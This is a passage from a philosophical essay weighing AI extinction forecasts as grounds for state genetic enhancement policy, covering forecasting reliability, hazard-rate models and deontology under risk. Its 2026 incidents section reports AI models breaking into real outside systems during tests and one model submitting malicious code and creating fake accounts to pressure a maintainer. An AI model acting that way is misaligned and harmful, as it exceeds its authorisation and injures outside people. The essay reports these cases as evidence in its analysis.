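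Some forecasters prefer to convert the answers to odds and take the geometric mean. That method fails on this survey because the researchers' answers included both 0 and 100, and a single answer at either extreme is enough to push the result to that extreme.

If every such catastrophe killed all eight billion people, the median forecast would imply 400 million expected deaths and the mean about 1.3 billion. A threshold deontologist who allowed rights to be overridden only when at least a billion expected deaths were at stake would reach opposite verdicts depending on whether they used the median or the mean.

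### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not use any of these figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for extinction by AI.

One way to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe is to count similar past events, as a car insurer does with accidents. This requires a reference class, a set of cases similar enough to the one in question. People have proposed the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution, but neither is much evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Another way is to derive the probability from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because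 they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate to large ones. We have no comparable data or theory for technology and politics.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's success with elections would be little evidence of skill at forecasting extinction, and that scoring cannot identify people who exaggerate rare dangers. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 per cent, and so rates a one-in-a-million danger at one in a hundred. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two disagree about only one event in a hundred, and then only slightly. With a floor of ε, the average gap between their scores on the usual logarithmic rule is of order ε². The random noise in the average after *N* forecasts is of order 1/√*N*, so the gap shows up only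 when *N* is around 1/ε⁴, which is a hundred million forecasts for a floor of 1 per cent.

They also object on political grounds. A liberal state, they hold, should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so those who want restrictions must justify their probabilities. They were discussing limits on AI development, but applied to reproduction, the principle rules out compulsion based on these forecasts. Lifting a ban could still be compatible with it, although a child who bears the risks of editing could ask for the same justification.

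Later work mostly supports their description of the evidence. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find that the field lacks resolved forecasts to check its methods against. They advise governments to use forecasts to build scenarios and set triggers for action, rather than plan around a single number. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) argues that there are not even clear frameworks for thinking about what would happen if AI systems designed their own successors.

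According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have now resolved. Both superforecasters and specialists underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so, and specialists gave it 8.6 per cent. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and specialists 24.6 per cent. Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups were almost equally accurate, partly because the specialists were more over-optimistic about green technology. Accuracy on these questions did not correlate significantly with beliefs about long-run risk.

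A government therefore cannot use the record to decide whether to believe 0.38 per cent or 3 per cent. The record does weaken two of Narayanan and Kapoor's subsidiary claims. They say that if anyone's figures deserve trust, the superforecasters' do, but the superforecasters have shown no overall advantage so far. They also suspect that forecasters exaggerate the danger. Progress in AI is not the same as danger, but the superforecasters' low figure depended partly on expecting slow progress, since they more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction when they assumed that human-level AI would arrive by 2070.

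Critics reply that a government that sets the numbers aside still has to decide what to do, and if it does nothing it acts as though the risk were small. A reader commenting on the essay makes a related point. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but if nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they know this. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and the reader asks whether policies shouldn't also help if it is high. Defenders of forecasting add that people who all call a catastrophe "unlikely" may disagree about how likely it is, which becomes clear when they give numbers.

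These replies succeed against anyone who treats the risk as zero, but they don't establish how likely catastrophe is. Uncertainty that could mean either a higher or a lower risk is a poor reason to give someone for infringing her rights. The replies work best for measures that impose little burden and that a government can reverse. Even a reliable forecast wouldn't settle the second premise of the override argument because, as Sarma and colleagues observe, a decision-maker can learn little from the chance of an event about whether a given action would change it.

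### Incidents and warnings in 2026

Recent incidents, as well as surveys, now support taking the danger seriously. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company explains in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, and that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes another test in which Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The model attacked just as often when the institute replayed the scenario and told it that its target was a real, unrelated person.

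People inside the AI companies have also become more outspoken. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies warned in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) of "a real risk" that AI capabilities will accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. In September, after a colleague resigned over similar concerns, Anthropic's head of alignment science put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade above 10 per cent (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). The safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026). In November, Axios reported that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released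 (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*).

Employees know things about unreleased models that outsiders don't, so their alarm deserves some weight. But knowing a model well does not give them a way to calculate the chance of extinction. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that the 10 per cent figure sounds scientific but has no data behind it. Her article also shows how easily such forecasts change when repeated, because it turns the researcher's "within the next decade" into "by 2030".

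The incidents are better evidence than the warnings, because outsiders can examine what the models did. They show that current models sometimes take harmful actions that nobody authorised, but not that a future model could defeat every attempt to stop it. Suppose, as a guess, that incidents like these are three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. By Bayes' rule, everyone should then triple their odds of catastrophe. Someone who began at 0.38 per cent would move to 1.1 per cent, someone at 5 per cent to about 14, and someone at 25 per cent to 50. All three would have good reason to worry more, but they would still disagree widely.

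### How much evidence a right demands

A state still needs a rule for how good its evidence must be before it infringes a right. The simplest rule is to act on the best estimate, treating the most credible probability as though it were well established. Every median in the table would then make AI a serious danger, since even a 0.38 per cent probability, applied to eight billion people, gives about 30 million expected deaths. The first premise of the override argument would hold for all three levels of policy, and the weakness of the forecast would not count even against compulsion. This result is hard to accept when using the mean instead of the median can triple the estimate.

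Legal standards of proof offer a stricter model. A civil claimant must usually show that a claim is more likely true than not, and a criminal prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. If the state had to prove that an AI catastrophe will happen, it would fail even the civil test on the medians in the table, none of which exceeds 50 per cent. It could instead try to prove that the risk is at least a certain size. Most of the 2023 researchers gave at least 5 per cent, but slightly fewer than half gave 10 per cent or more. If each researcher is equally likely to be right, "at least 5 per cent" passes the civil test and "at least 10 per cent" narrowly fails it. Neither is beyond reasonable doubt, because three quarters of the superforecasters put extinction at 1 per cent or less. The result depends heavily on which claim the state has to prove, and a government keen to act would choose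 one that is easy to prove.

A third approach lets the state rely only on what the different expert groups agree about. When the organisers of the 2022 tournament asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among existential risks, both superforecasters and specialists gave AI the largest share. This agreement supports spending public money on the problem, and it could support subsidising voluntary enhancement if the groups also agreed that enhancement would help. It does not support compulsion, because the groups' estimates of the danger differ eightfold.

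Agreement among forecasters can also be misleading. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models and got a median of 10 per cent, with the middle 90 per cent of models between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. The models' answers vary far less than the researchers' do, probably because the models were trained on the same published estimates. Human experts who read and quote one another may also be less independent than they look. Another problem with requiring agreement is that it gives a veto to any group that refuses to change its view.

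The last approach requires stronger evidence for infringements that are graver and harder to undo. It is the most attractive of the four, but the usual reason for it, that it minimises the expected harm from mistakes, does not support it here. Suppose *W* is the harm of infringing rights for nothing, *H* is the harm of failing to prevent a catastrophe, and *p* is the chance that the policy would prevent it. Minimising expected harm means acting when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*W*, or when *p* > *W*/(*W* + *H*). In a criminal trial, if convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the jury should require a probability of guilt of at least 10/11, or 91 per cent. But if a state compels a million women to use enhancement, and doing so for nothing would be as bad as a million deaths, the same rule requires only about a 1 in 8,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe that would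 kill eight billion people.

If we weigh only the harm each mistake would do, a low probability of catastrophe is therefore enough to justify even compulsion, because extinction would be so much worse than any other mistake. The best available reason to require near-certainty instead is Narayanan and Kapoor's, that a state owes the people it forces a justification they can examine. A woman forced to undergo egg retrieval deserves a better justification than the median of guesses that most forecasters cannot explain. National security officials may accept a different standard for themselves. In IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a 2026 survey of national security leaders, 61 per cent put the chance of an AI-induced catastrophe at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to pursue American leadership in AI. But they did not have to justify their estimates or thresholds to anyone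 whose body was at stake.

| Standard | Permit | Promote | Compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | Justified if the expected benefit outweighs the child's and the public's claims | Justified if it also outweighs the pressure on parents and the harm to equal standing | Justified if the expected benefit is large enough |
| Standard of proof | Depends on the size of risk the state must prove | Depends on the same choice | Fails beyond reasonable doubt |
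| Agreement across groups | Supported only as a response to a small risk | Supports funding, if experts agree that enhancement works | Fails |
| Rising standard | Selection hardly needs a forecast; editing needs strong evidence of safety | Needs moderate evidence of danger and benefit | Fails on present evidence |

The rising standard has a serious drawback. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, it may be too late to act. A state that requires near-certainty before compelling anyone would have to accept that compulsion might come too late to help. This drawback is smaller for embryo selection, which a state can permit without deciding whether the true probability is 0.38 per cent or 25 per cent. A high probability might justify research into safer editing methods now, but it would not by itself justify using an unsafe one, since an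 injured child could reasonably ask what the injury was expected to achieve.

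## A calculation of how much enhanced children would lower the risk

Even with a reliable forecast of AI catastrophe, we would still need to know how much enhanced children could do to prevent it. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, the founder of the Berkeley Genomics Project, tries to estimate this in his 2026 FAQ, *Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* He uses "reprogenetics" for techniques that let parents choose their future children's genes. By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, he means an AI that can reason and improve itself so well that it would probably take over the world soon after being built.

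His calculation starts from a hazard rate, the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. If the hazard rate is *h*, the chance of getting through *t* years without AGI is (1 − *h*)ᵗ. Suppose enhanced people would make the world safe in year 50, and that a faster effort would let them do it in year 40. The extra speed is worthless if AGI arrives before year 40, when both efforts are too late, and also if it would have arrived after year 50, when both have already succeeded. It matters only if AGI would have arrived in the ten years between, so the reduction in risk is

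(1 − *h*)⁴⁰ − (1 − *h*)⁵⁰.

At a hazard rate of 5 per cent, the reduction in risk is 0.129 − 0.077, or about 5 percentage points. At 10 per cent it is about 1 point. Benson-Tilsen gives both figures and argues that lowering the risk of extinction by even one point is very valuable. He doesn't calculate the reduction for higher rates, but at 20 per cent the same formula gives about 0.01 points.

| Hazard rate per year | Median wait for AGI | Chance of AGI within 15 years | Value of safety in year 40 rather than 50 |
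|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | 14% | 6.4 points |
| 2% | 34 years | 26% | 8.2 points |
| 5% | 14 years | 54% | 5.2 points |
| 10% | 7 years | 79% | 1.0 point |
| 20% | 3 years | 96% | 0.01 points |

The ten years are not worth much more than 8 points under any constant hazard rate. If AGI is very unlikely in any given year, a decade carries little danger, and if it is very likely, AGI has almost certainly arrived before year 40.

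Uncertainty about the hazard rate strengthens Benson-Tilsen's case. Someone who thinks annual rates of 20 per cent and 2 per cent are equally likely should average the risk reductions calculated at each rate. This gives about 4 points, even though the median wait on that view is only eight years. A constant rate with the same median gives 2 points. The reduction therefore depends heavily on the chance that AGI takes much longer than most people expect, which is why he argues mainly against being very confident of an early date rather than for a particular one.

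### What the sum takes for granted

Benson-Tilsen set out a fuller model in *The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022). In that model nobody solves anything for the first 20 years after the technique becomes available, because the children are growing up. The enhanced adults then work through ten stages of research, one after another, which take two years each on average. Success therefore comes about 40 years after the technique does, but it could come sooner or later. If *f*(*t*) is the probability density for the plan taking *t* years, and *F* is the cumulative probability that AGI has arrived by a given date, then having the technique in year *s*₁ instead of year *s*₂ lowers the risk by

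∫ *f*(*t*) [*F*(*t* + *s*₂) − *F*(*t* + *s*₁)] d*t*.

This is the same simple sum, averaged over all the times the plan might take. With a hazard rate of 5 per cent, having the technique in 10 years instead of 20 lowers the risk by 3.2 percentage points, and having it in 5 years instead of 10 lowers it by 2.3.

The older model shows that the FAQ's example is generous. If enhanced children need 40 years to grow up and do the research, they can succeed in year 40 only if a technique is ready today, and no clinic has one. The AI researcher Beren Millidge estimates in *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025) that large-scale use of the necessary techniques is 15 to 30 years away. If extra effort made them available in 20 years instead of 30, the risk in Benson-Tilsen's model would fall by 1.9 percentage points at a hazard rate of 5 per cent and by 0.14 points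 at 10 per cent.

Both versions also assume that AGI always kills everyone unless the plan succeeds. *The benefit of intervening sooner* states this assumption and tells readers to scale the results down by the chance that the world survives for some other reason. It treats the arrival of AGI and the progress of the plan as independent. It also gives enhanced people a very high chance of solving alignment within 50 years, which Benson-Tilsen calls "arguably optimistic". He grants that some readers will doubt that anyone could speed up such a plan by five or ten years. In *New cause area*, a forum post from March 2026, he describes some of the background assumptions as "rather questionable" and claims a benefit of only "a percentage point or something".

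### The example programme

Leaving a step out of an estimate means assuming it is certain. Nobody has measured the numbers needed to add the missing steps, so the ones below are only illustrations.

| Step | Illustrative probability or share | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| AGI would arrive between years 40 and 50 | 0.05 | 5% |
| Its arrival would lead to catastrophe | 0.25 | 1.25% |
| The technique works and comes into wide use | 0.2 | 0.25% |
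| Enhanced people avert the catastrophe | 0.2 | 0.05% |
| One programme's share of the ten-year speed-up | 0.02 | 0.001% |

The product is 1 in 100,000. The last factor is 0.02 because laboratories, companies and other states would do most of the work of bringing success forward by ten years. That share means one national programme would bring it forward by about ten weeks.

The example programme is an imagined state enhancement programme that cuts the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000. To keep the arithmetic simple, the calculation treats every AI catastrophe as extinction. With eight billion people alive, the programme saves 80,000 lives in expectation. This is a large number for a public health measure, but far smaller than the 400 million expected deaths from a 5 per cent chance of extinction.

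The difference matters most for compulsion. Under the rule of minimising expected harm, a state would be justified in compelling a million women to use enhancement only if this had at least about a 1 in 8,000 chance of preventing extinction. The example programme has less than a tenth of that chance, so compulsion would be unjustified here even under a rule that gives rights no special weight.

But the result is sensitive to its inputs. Doubling each of the four guessed factors gives 1 in 6,250, enough for compulsion to pass the test, while halving them gives 1 in 1.6 million. No evidence rules out either set of guesses. The hazard rate matters even more. With the other four factors unchanged, a hazard rate of 10 per cent gives about 1 in 500,000, and 20 per cent gives about 1 in 42 million, or roughly 190 expected lives.

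### The multiple-stage fallacy

Multiplying many guessed probabilities deserves suspicion, because it can make almost anything look improbable. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates this with a forecast that the American statistician Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50 per cent chance at each and put the chance of passing all six at about 2 per cent. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the remaining two, while prediction markets put Trump's chance at 75 per cent.

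Each probability in such a chain should be conditional on the success of every earlier stage, as Silver knew. But according to Arbital, people find it hard to imagine how much an actual run of successes would change their minds. They also overlook other routes to the same result. Trump, for example, won so many delegates that the convention fight in Silver's last stage never happened. And since most people avoid giving extreme probabilities, a sceptic can push the answer towards zero by adding stages. Eliezer Yudkowsky says he has never reasoned this way and advises others not to.

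That goes too far, because the chance that several things all happen is the product of their probabilities, as long as each probability assumes that the earlier things have happened. Benson-Tilsen's shorter calculation avoids the fallacy only by giving the missing steps a probability of 1, which is a bolder guess than 0.2. It makes more sense to keep all the steps and look for Silver's mistakes in them.

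Some correlations between the steps raise the estimate and others lower it. The chance that enhanced people avert the catastrophe should be estimated for a world in which AGI has not been built for 40 years and a strong enhancement technique is in wide use. In that world, people have probably either restrained AI development or found AGI very hard to build, and a generation of exceptional researchers has time to work. Their chance of success might be 0.5 instead of 0.2, which would raise the programme's effect to 1 in 40,000. But 40 years of ordinary safety research should also have lowered the 0.25 chance that AGI leads to catastrophe.

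The chain may also leave out routes to success. Benson-Tilsen suggests that enhanced people who failed to solve alignment might still find a way to enforce a stronger ban on AGI, improve how societies make decisions, or develop better methods of enhancement. If the 0.2 covers only solving alignment, and two other routes each have an independent 0.1 chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.35. But the routes are not independent, since they all depend on the technique working and the people using their abilities well.

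Enhancement might lower the risk even before the children grow up. Companies justify building AGI largely by the cures and wealth it would bring, and Benson-Tilsen hopes that a credible plan to get these from human brainpower would weaken that case. He guesses that the effect is "presumably not very large", because many developers want money or status. A commenter on *New cause area* doubts that there is any effect, arguing that developers are not responding to a shortage of clever people. They build AGI because they think they can, and they expect it to be cheaper than the cleverest humans, easier to control and available much sooner. The commenter is probably right about the companies. Voters and legislators might be easier to sway, but a promise of clever adults in the 2040s seems unlikely to compete with products on sale now.

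Corrections of this kind could plausibly make the example programme's effect about five times larger. The programme would then lower the risk by 1 in 20,000, still far less than the 5 percentage points given by the hazard-rate calculation alone.

### Whether cleverer people would raise the risk

All the figures so far are based on the assumption that enhancement lowers the risk. It could also raise the risk, because cleverer people might build dangerous AI sooner. Multiplying probabilities cannot show such an increase, because the product is never negative.

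In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (HIA stands for human intelligence amplification), Benson-Tilsen's quickest reply is a version of the reversal test, which he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He argues that making people less intelligent would not reduce existential risk, and that it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were the best one, so raising intelligence would probably reduce the risk. He adds that this is "not actually a proof of course".

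The test is weaker than it looks. Its opening premise is open to doubt, since a slightly less intelligent humanity might have taken another century to get near AGI and used the time well. The test also compares levels of intelligence, whereas the proposal is to raise some people's intelligence quickly. Laws, schools and informal norms have adapted to people as they are. If a sudden change disrupted them, the present level could be safer than a higher one simply because everyone is used to it. Benson-Tilsen raises this point against his own position in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, where he collects every reason he can find to think enhancement would increase the danger.

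The most troubling of those reasons concern what limits each kind of work. Progress towards AGI depends heavily on difficult ideas, which enhanced people would supply. Regulation depends more on explaining the danger patiently and giving voters and officials, most of whom would not be enhanced, time to absorb it. AI companies also offer money and status, which could attract enhanced people. Alignment research is harder to divide among many people than research on making AI more capable, and it offers fewer useful experiments. Enhancement might also make people more capable without making them wiser, which Benson-Tilsen compares to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength without an adult's self-control. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu base a case for moral enhancement on a similar fear.

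On the other side, he argues in *HIA and X-risk part 1* that good outcomes need more ideas than bad ones. An AI that wreaks havoc is much easier to make than one that reliably benefits people, so extra brainpower should help most with the harder task. The builders of AGI also have only one chance to get it right, which favours people who can work things out in advance. He expects smarter researchers to see the danger more readily, and thinks AGI developers would find it harder to continue if large numbers of obviously brilliant people warned against it.

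A small extension of the hazard-rate calculation shows how much these effects matter. Suppose that the world would become safe by other means in year 50, and that enhancement would bring this forward to year 40. The first enhanced adults start work in year 20, and some of them join AI companies. If they raise the annual hazard rate from 5 to 7.4 per cent until the world is safe, the whole benefit disappears, because 0.95²⁰ × 0.926²⁰ almost equals 0.95⁵⁰. If enhancement has only a 20 per cent chance of bringing safety forward, a rise to about 5.4 per cent is enough to cancel the benefit. In that case, the plan would be harmful overall even if enhanced people sped up the arrival of AGI by slightly less than a tenth.

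The behavior of existing geniuses is some guide to whether enhanced children would help lower the risk. A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* points out that several million people have an IQ above 145 and almost none of them work on AI risk, even now that the warnings are well known. The commenter takes this as a sign that intelligence has little to do with good strategic judgment. Most of those millions aren't building AGI either, but many of the smartest are, at well-funded companies. Benson-Tilsen replies to the commenter that this point makes good parenting and research into other traits more important, but he still expects enhancement to be valuable.

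How much enhanced children would lower the risk may depend on how strong the enhancement is. Benson-Tilsen observes that alignment gains most from having more extremely clever people, while research on AI capabilities also gains from people who are only somewhat cleverer. He aims to let parents who want it have children with an expected IQ of around 175, which is close to one in a million. The embryo selection on sale today offers 5 to 7 points, if the companies' models are right. By his reasoning, a state that subsidised today's service would help the AI companies at least as much as the people trying to make AI safe. This is a problem for the override argument, because mild enhancement faces the fewest objections on the child's behalf.

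Millidge's main objection is that enhanced people would be harder to align than AI. Engineers can read much of an AI's reasoning, control what it learns from, copy it, and return it to an earlier state if it goes wrong. Parents and governments can do none of this with a person. Humans are known to scheme and to be corrupted by power, and studies of genes and personality are least informative about the extreme cases, which are the ones that matter here. Every enhanced child would also be different, so success with one would not carry over to the rest. Millidge argues that if people cannot align a machine they designed and can inspect, they have no hope of aligning a population of geniuses.

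In *Why would making humans smarter help?* Yudkowsky and Soares deny that there is a major problem of this kind, because enhanced people would have essentially the same brains and emotions as everyone else. They accept that a group assigned to build superintelligence might try to seize power, and propose choosing visibly altruistic people, enhancing them slowly and putting them in a well-designed institution. *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, a reply to Millidge, adds that people who grow up in ordinary families and societies will probably have fairly ordinary values, and that most will think it wrong to kill or rob others. It also argues that biological change would be slow enough for governments to follow, and that less able people would probably keep their jobs much longer than they would alongside AI. In a comment on that reply, another writer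 says that even one psychopath in a hundred would be tolerable, since the other 99 people could deal with him.

The replies are more convincing about a modest programme than about the future Millidge fears. In that future, spending on the scale of AI data centres, about a trillion dollars a year, would produce some ten million children annually in artificial wombs, with IQs that could reach 300, and ordinary people would soon depend on them. A few thousand gifted children spread among ordinary families would not have that kind of power, but they would also be less likely to save anyone. A programme large enough to raise the chance of success much above 0.2 would be closer to the one Millidge fears.

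### Children born now and AGI in the 2030s

A child born in 2027 will turn 18 in 2045. Benson-Tilsen accepts that enhancing children is "almost totally useless" if AGI arrives within 15 years. Among 59 AI safety leaders surveyed in February 2026, the median date for a 50 per cent chance of AGI was 2033, and nobody's was later than 2045. The survey defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90 per cent of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. An AI able to take over the world would have to be more capable than that, so the dates may be somewhat early for Benson-Tilsen's purposes. Without adjusting for this, a median of 2033 fits a constant hazard rate of about 10 per cent a year.

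Benson-Tilsen thinks it is unreasonable to be more than 80 per cent sure of AGI within 15 years, which corresponds to a constant annual hazard rate of just over 10 per cent. He thinks current AI is far behind people, particularly at learning from few examples and coming up with good new concepts, and that it has improved so quickly mainly by absorbing what people had already worked out and written down. He also doubts that automated coding will greatly speed up the research that matters most, because coding is not what limits it.

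A proof announced in November 2026 counts against the part about new concepts. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. MoveTheNeedle.news reports in *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) that Alpöge guided the search and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Two organisations that support computer-checked mathematics endorsed the proof the next day. Claude had no existing human proof to copy. Benson-Tilsen has said that he never expressed much doubt about AI proving theorems, and the proof does not show that AGI is a few years away. Still, anyone who thought AGI was distant because AI lacked original ideas should now expect it sooner.

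Enhanced people are meant to relieve a supposed shortage of genius, but the proof shows that AI has begun to supply genius in mathematics. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a computer can check a proof, whereas nobody has a comparable way to check a plan for aligning a superintelligence. If they are right, the shortage is of people who can judge such plans and whose motives others can trust, qualities that an IQ score predicts poorly.

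Benson-Tilsen's best answer to the problem of timing is that a halt to AI development would lengthen the time available. A year in which nobody can build AGI lowers the risk as much as reaching safety a year earlier. If the hazard is 5 per cent a year and 49 dangerous years remain, the chance of surviving is 0.95⁴⁹ either way. He argues that a halt needs a plan for what follows, and compares a pause without one to bailing out a boat without patching the hull. A ban could be enforced against the largest training runs, because they need huge data centres, but not against theoretical work that a few people can do on ordinary computers. Some hazard would therefore remain. The longer the halt lasted, the more useful a generation of enhanced adults might become.

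On the figures in the table at the start of this section, if a halt reduced the hazard rate from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, the value of reaching safety ten years sooner would rise from about 1 percentage point to about 8. The halt itself would add far more, raising the chance of getting through 50 years without AGI from 0.5 per cent to 36 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares also want the halt to come first. A government that starts an enhancement programme while the race continues is relying on AGI to take decades longer than the safety leaders expect.

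## The skier and the hijacked airliner as tests of when danger overrides a right

The example programme would cut the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000. Whether that could justify infringing someone's rights depends on how moral constraints work when the facts are uncertain. Philosophers have mostly studied this question using a case unrelated to AI.

Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, imagine a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. A woman with a rifle can save them only by shooting him. She believes she should kill a would-be murderer to protect his victims but must never kill an innocent person, even one who endangers others by accident. She cannot tell whether the skier knows what he is doing.

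Telling her to shoot him if he is guilty and spare him if he is innocent is no use, because people need a rule for acting on the information they have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates this with another of Jackson's cases. A doctor can choose among three drugs for a patient's minor skin complaint. Drug A will probably relieve it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill him, but she has no way to tell which. The doctor should obviously prescribe drug A, although she knows that one of the others would be better.

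An absolutist has trouble saying how likely the skier's innocence must be to rule out shooting. If any chance of innocence is enough, similar reasoning rules out almost every act, since it might break some forgotten promise. Absolutists could ignore very small chances of wrongdoing, as Barrington (2022) notes in *Deontological decision theory*, but they would still have to say how small. If only certainty of his innocence rules out shooting, the constraint never applies, because nobody is ever certain. The natural compromise is a threshold in between, such as letting the woman shoot only if the skier is at least 95 per cent likely to be guilty.

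If a second skier on another slope threatens ten other people, and each skier is independently 96 per cent likely to be guilty, the woman may shoot either one because each probability meets the rule's threshold. But the chance that both are guilty is 0.96 × 0.96, or about 92 per cent, so the rule forbids shooting both, even though that involves nothing beyond the two shots it permits individually. With 17 such skiers, the chance that at least one is innocent is about 50 per cent.

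Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, uses this problem to argue against absolutism in general. His main example is the criminal trial. Courts that convict on anything less than certainty will eventually punish an innocent person, so an absolute ban on knowingly punishing the innocent threatens to forbid criminal justice. In a blog post, *Here, I refute lexical priority theories in ethics*, he applies the skiers' figures to two defendants. An absolutist might try to limit the total risk instead of the risk in each trial, but then a jury that had already convicted someone with a 4 per cent chance of innocence might need to be 99 per cent sure next time, while another jury needed to be only 95 per cent sure.

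### Replies to the two-skier problem

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied in 2008 that constraints of this kind protect individuals. Each skier can demand that the woman be sure enough about him before she shoots, but the two skiers don't form a further person who can demand that she be sure enough about the pair. On their view, she may therefore shoot both if she is sure enough about each, and courts may keep holding trials as long as they are careful with each defendant.

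Huemer answers with a soldier named Joe, who can end a just war in more than one way, each of which would save far more lives than it took. Suppose Joe may impose at most a 10 per cent risk on any innocent person. He could shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent non-combatant. Or he could destroy one of ten cities, chosen at random by a computer, and kill a million innocent people. No resident faces a risk above 10 per cent, so the individual rule forbids shooting the brother but allows Joe to destroy the city.

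Tenenbaum (2017) gives a similar counterexample in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*. A man wants to drive to a shop for running shoes, but officials warn him that his car will release a virus that is almost certain to kill exactly one person somewhere on Earth. He is not permitted to drive, even though each person's risk is about 1 in 7 billion, less than the risk he normally imposes on a passenger.

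These cases matter for germline editing because a state programme would spread its risks over many children. Suppose a state edits 100,000 embryos with a technique that seriously injures one child in 10,000. Each child's risk is small, but about ten children will probably be injured, and at least one almost certainly will be. A government that defended the programme by looking at one child at a time would be making the same excuse as the shoe-buyer. States also accept deaths from roads and vaccines, so the injuries alone don't rule the programme out, but the government has to justify the total number of them.

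Tenenbaum's own solution starts from the idea that moral rules apply to what people do intentionally. He treats killing someone, endangering someone and exposing someone to a trivial risk as different kinds of act with different rules, not as one wrong multiplied by different probabilities. On this view, the woman may shoot a skier only if she knows that he is a murderer. If she knows this about both skiers, she may shoot both without having to multiply any probabilities.

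A related problem arises when acts accumulate. A soldier may know that each person he targets is a combatant, and also know that in a long war he will eventually make a mistake. Tenenbaum accepts that a series of acts can be wrong even if each act in it is permissible. His example is a man who occasionally brings his dog to an office where an unknown colleague has an allergy that would be triggered only by being stuck in the lift with the dog for a long time. The man does nothing wrong until he takes a job operating the lift and brings the dog every day. The series is then a separate act, and he is responsible for it. By the same reasoning, setting up a national embryo editing programme is a different act from editing one embryo.

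Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, tries to show that the bar need not be arbitrary. His main example is a man who may have promised to help a friend paint her house but would rather watch a game. For someone who takes promises very seriously, the outcomes from best to worst are keeping a real promise, watching the game with no promise broken, painting without having promised, and breaking a promise. Let *p* be the chance that he promised. Painting has a chance *p* of leading to one of the two best outcomes, and watching the game has a chance 1 − *p*. Whatever *p* is, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach each of the other levels of goodness. So if *p* is at least one half, painting is at least as likely to reach every level, and more likely to reach some, which makes it the better choice.

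That gives a threshold of 50 per cent, derived from a very weak principle of rational choice. This is very low, and Tarsney treats it as a minimum. He grants that a judge should hardly feel free to punish someone with a 49 per cent chance of innocence. In the case of the two skiers, he holds that the woman faces two choices and should judge each separately, even if she could kill both men with one bullet. But if she can only shoot both or neither, she has a single choice and should judge the combined risk. Whether she may kill two people with one bullet then depends on whether she could have used two bullets instead, which he admits is extremely counterintuitive.

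Some absolutists can avoid the problem more cleanly. Lee-Stronach proves in *Morality, Uncertainty* that the problem affects theories that judge an act by its own risks, without comparing the act with its alternatives. An absolutist could instead forbid any act that carries more risk of wrongdoing than another available act. This version would not help the override argument, because it would require a state to choose the policy with the lowest risk of wrongdoing, however much good another policy might do.

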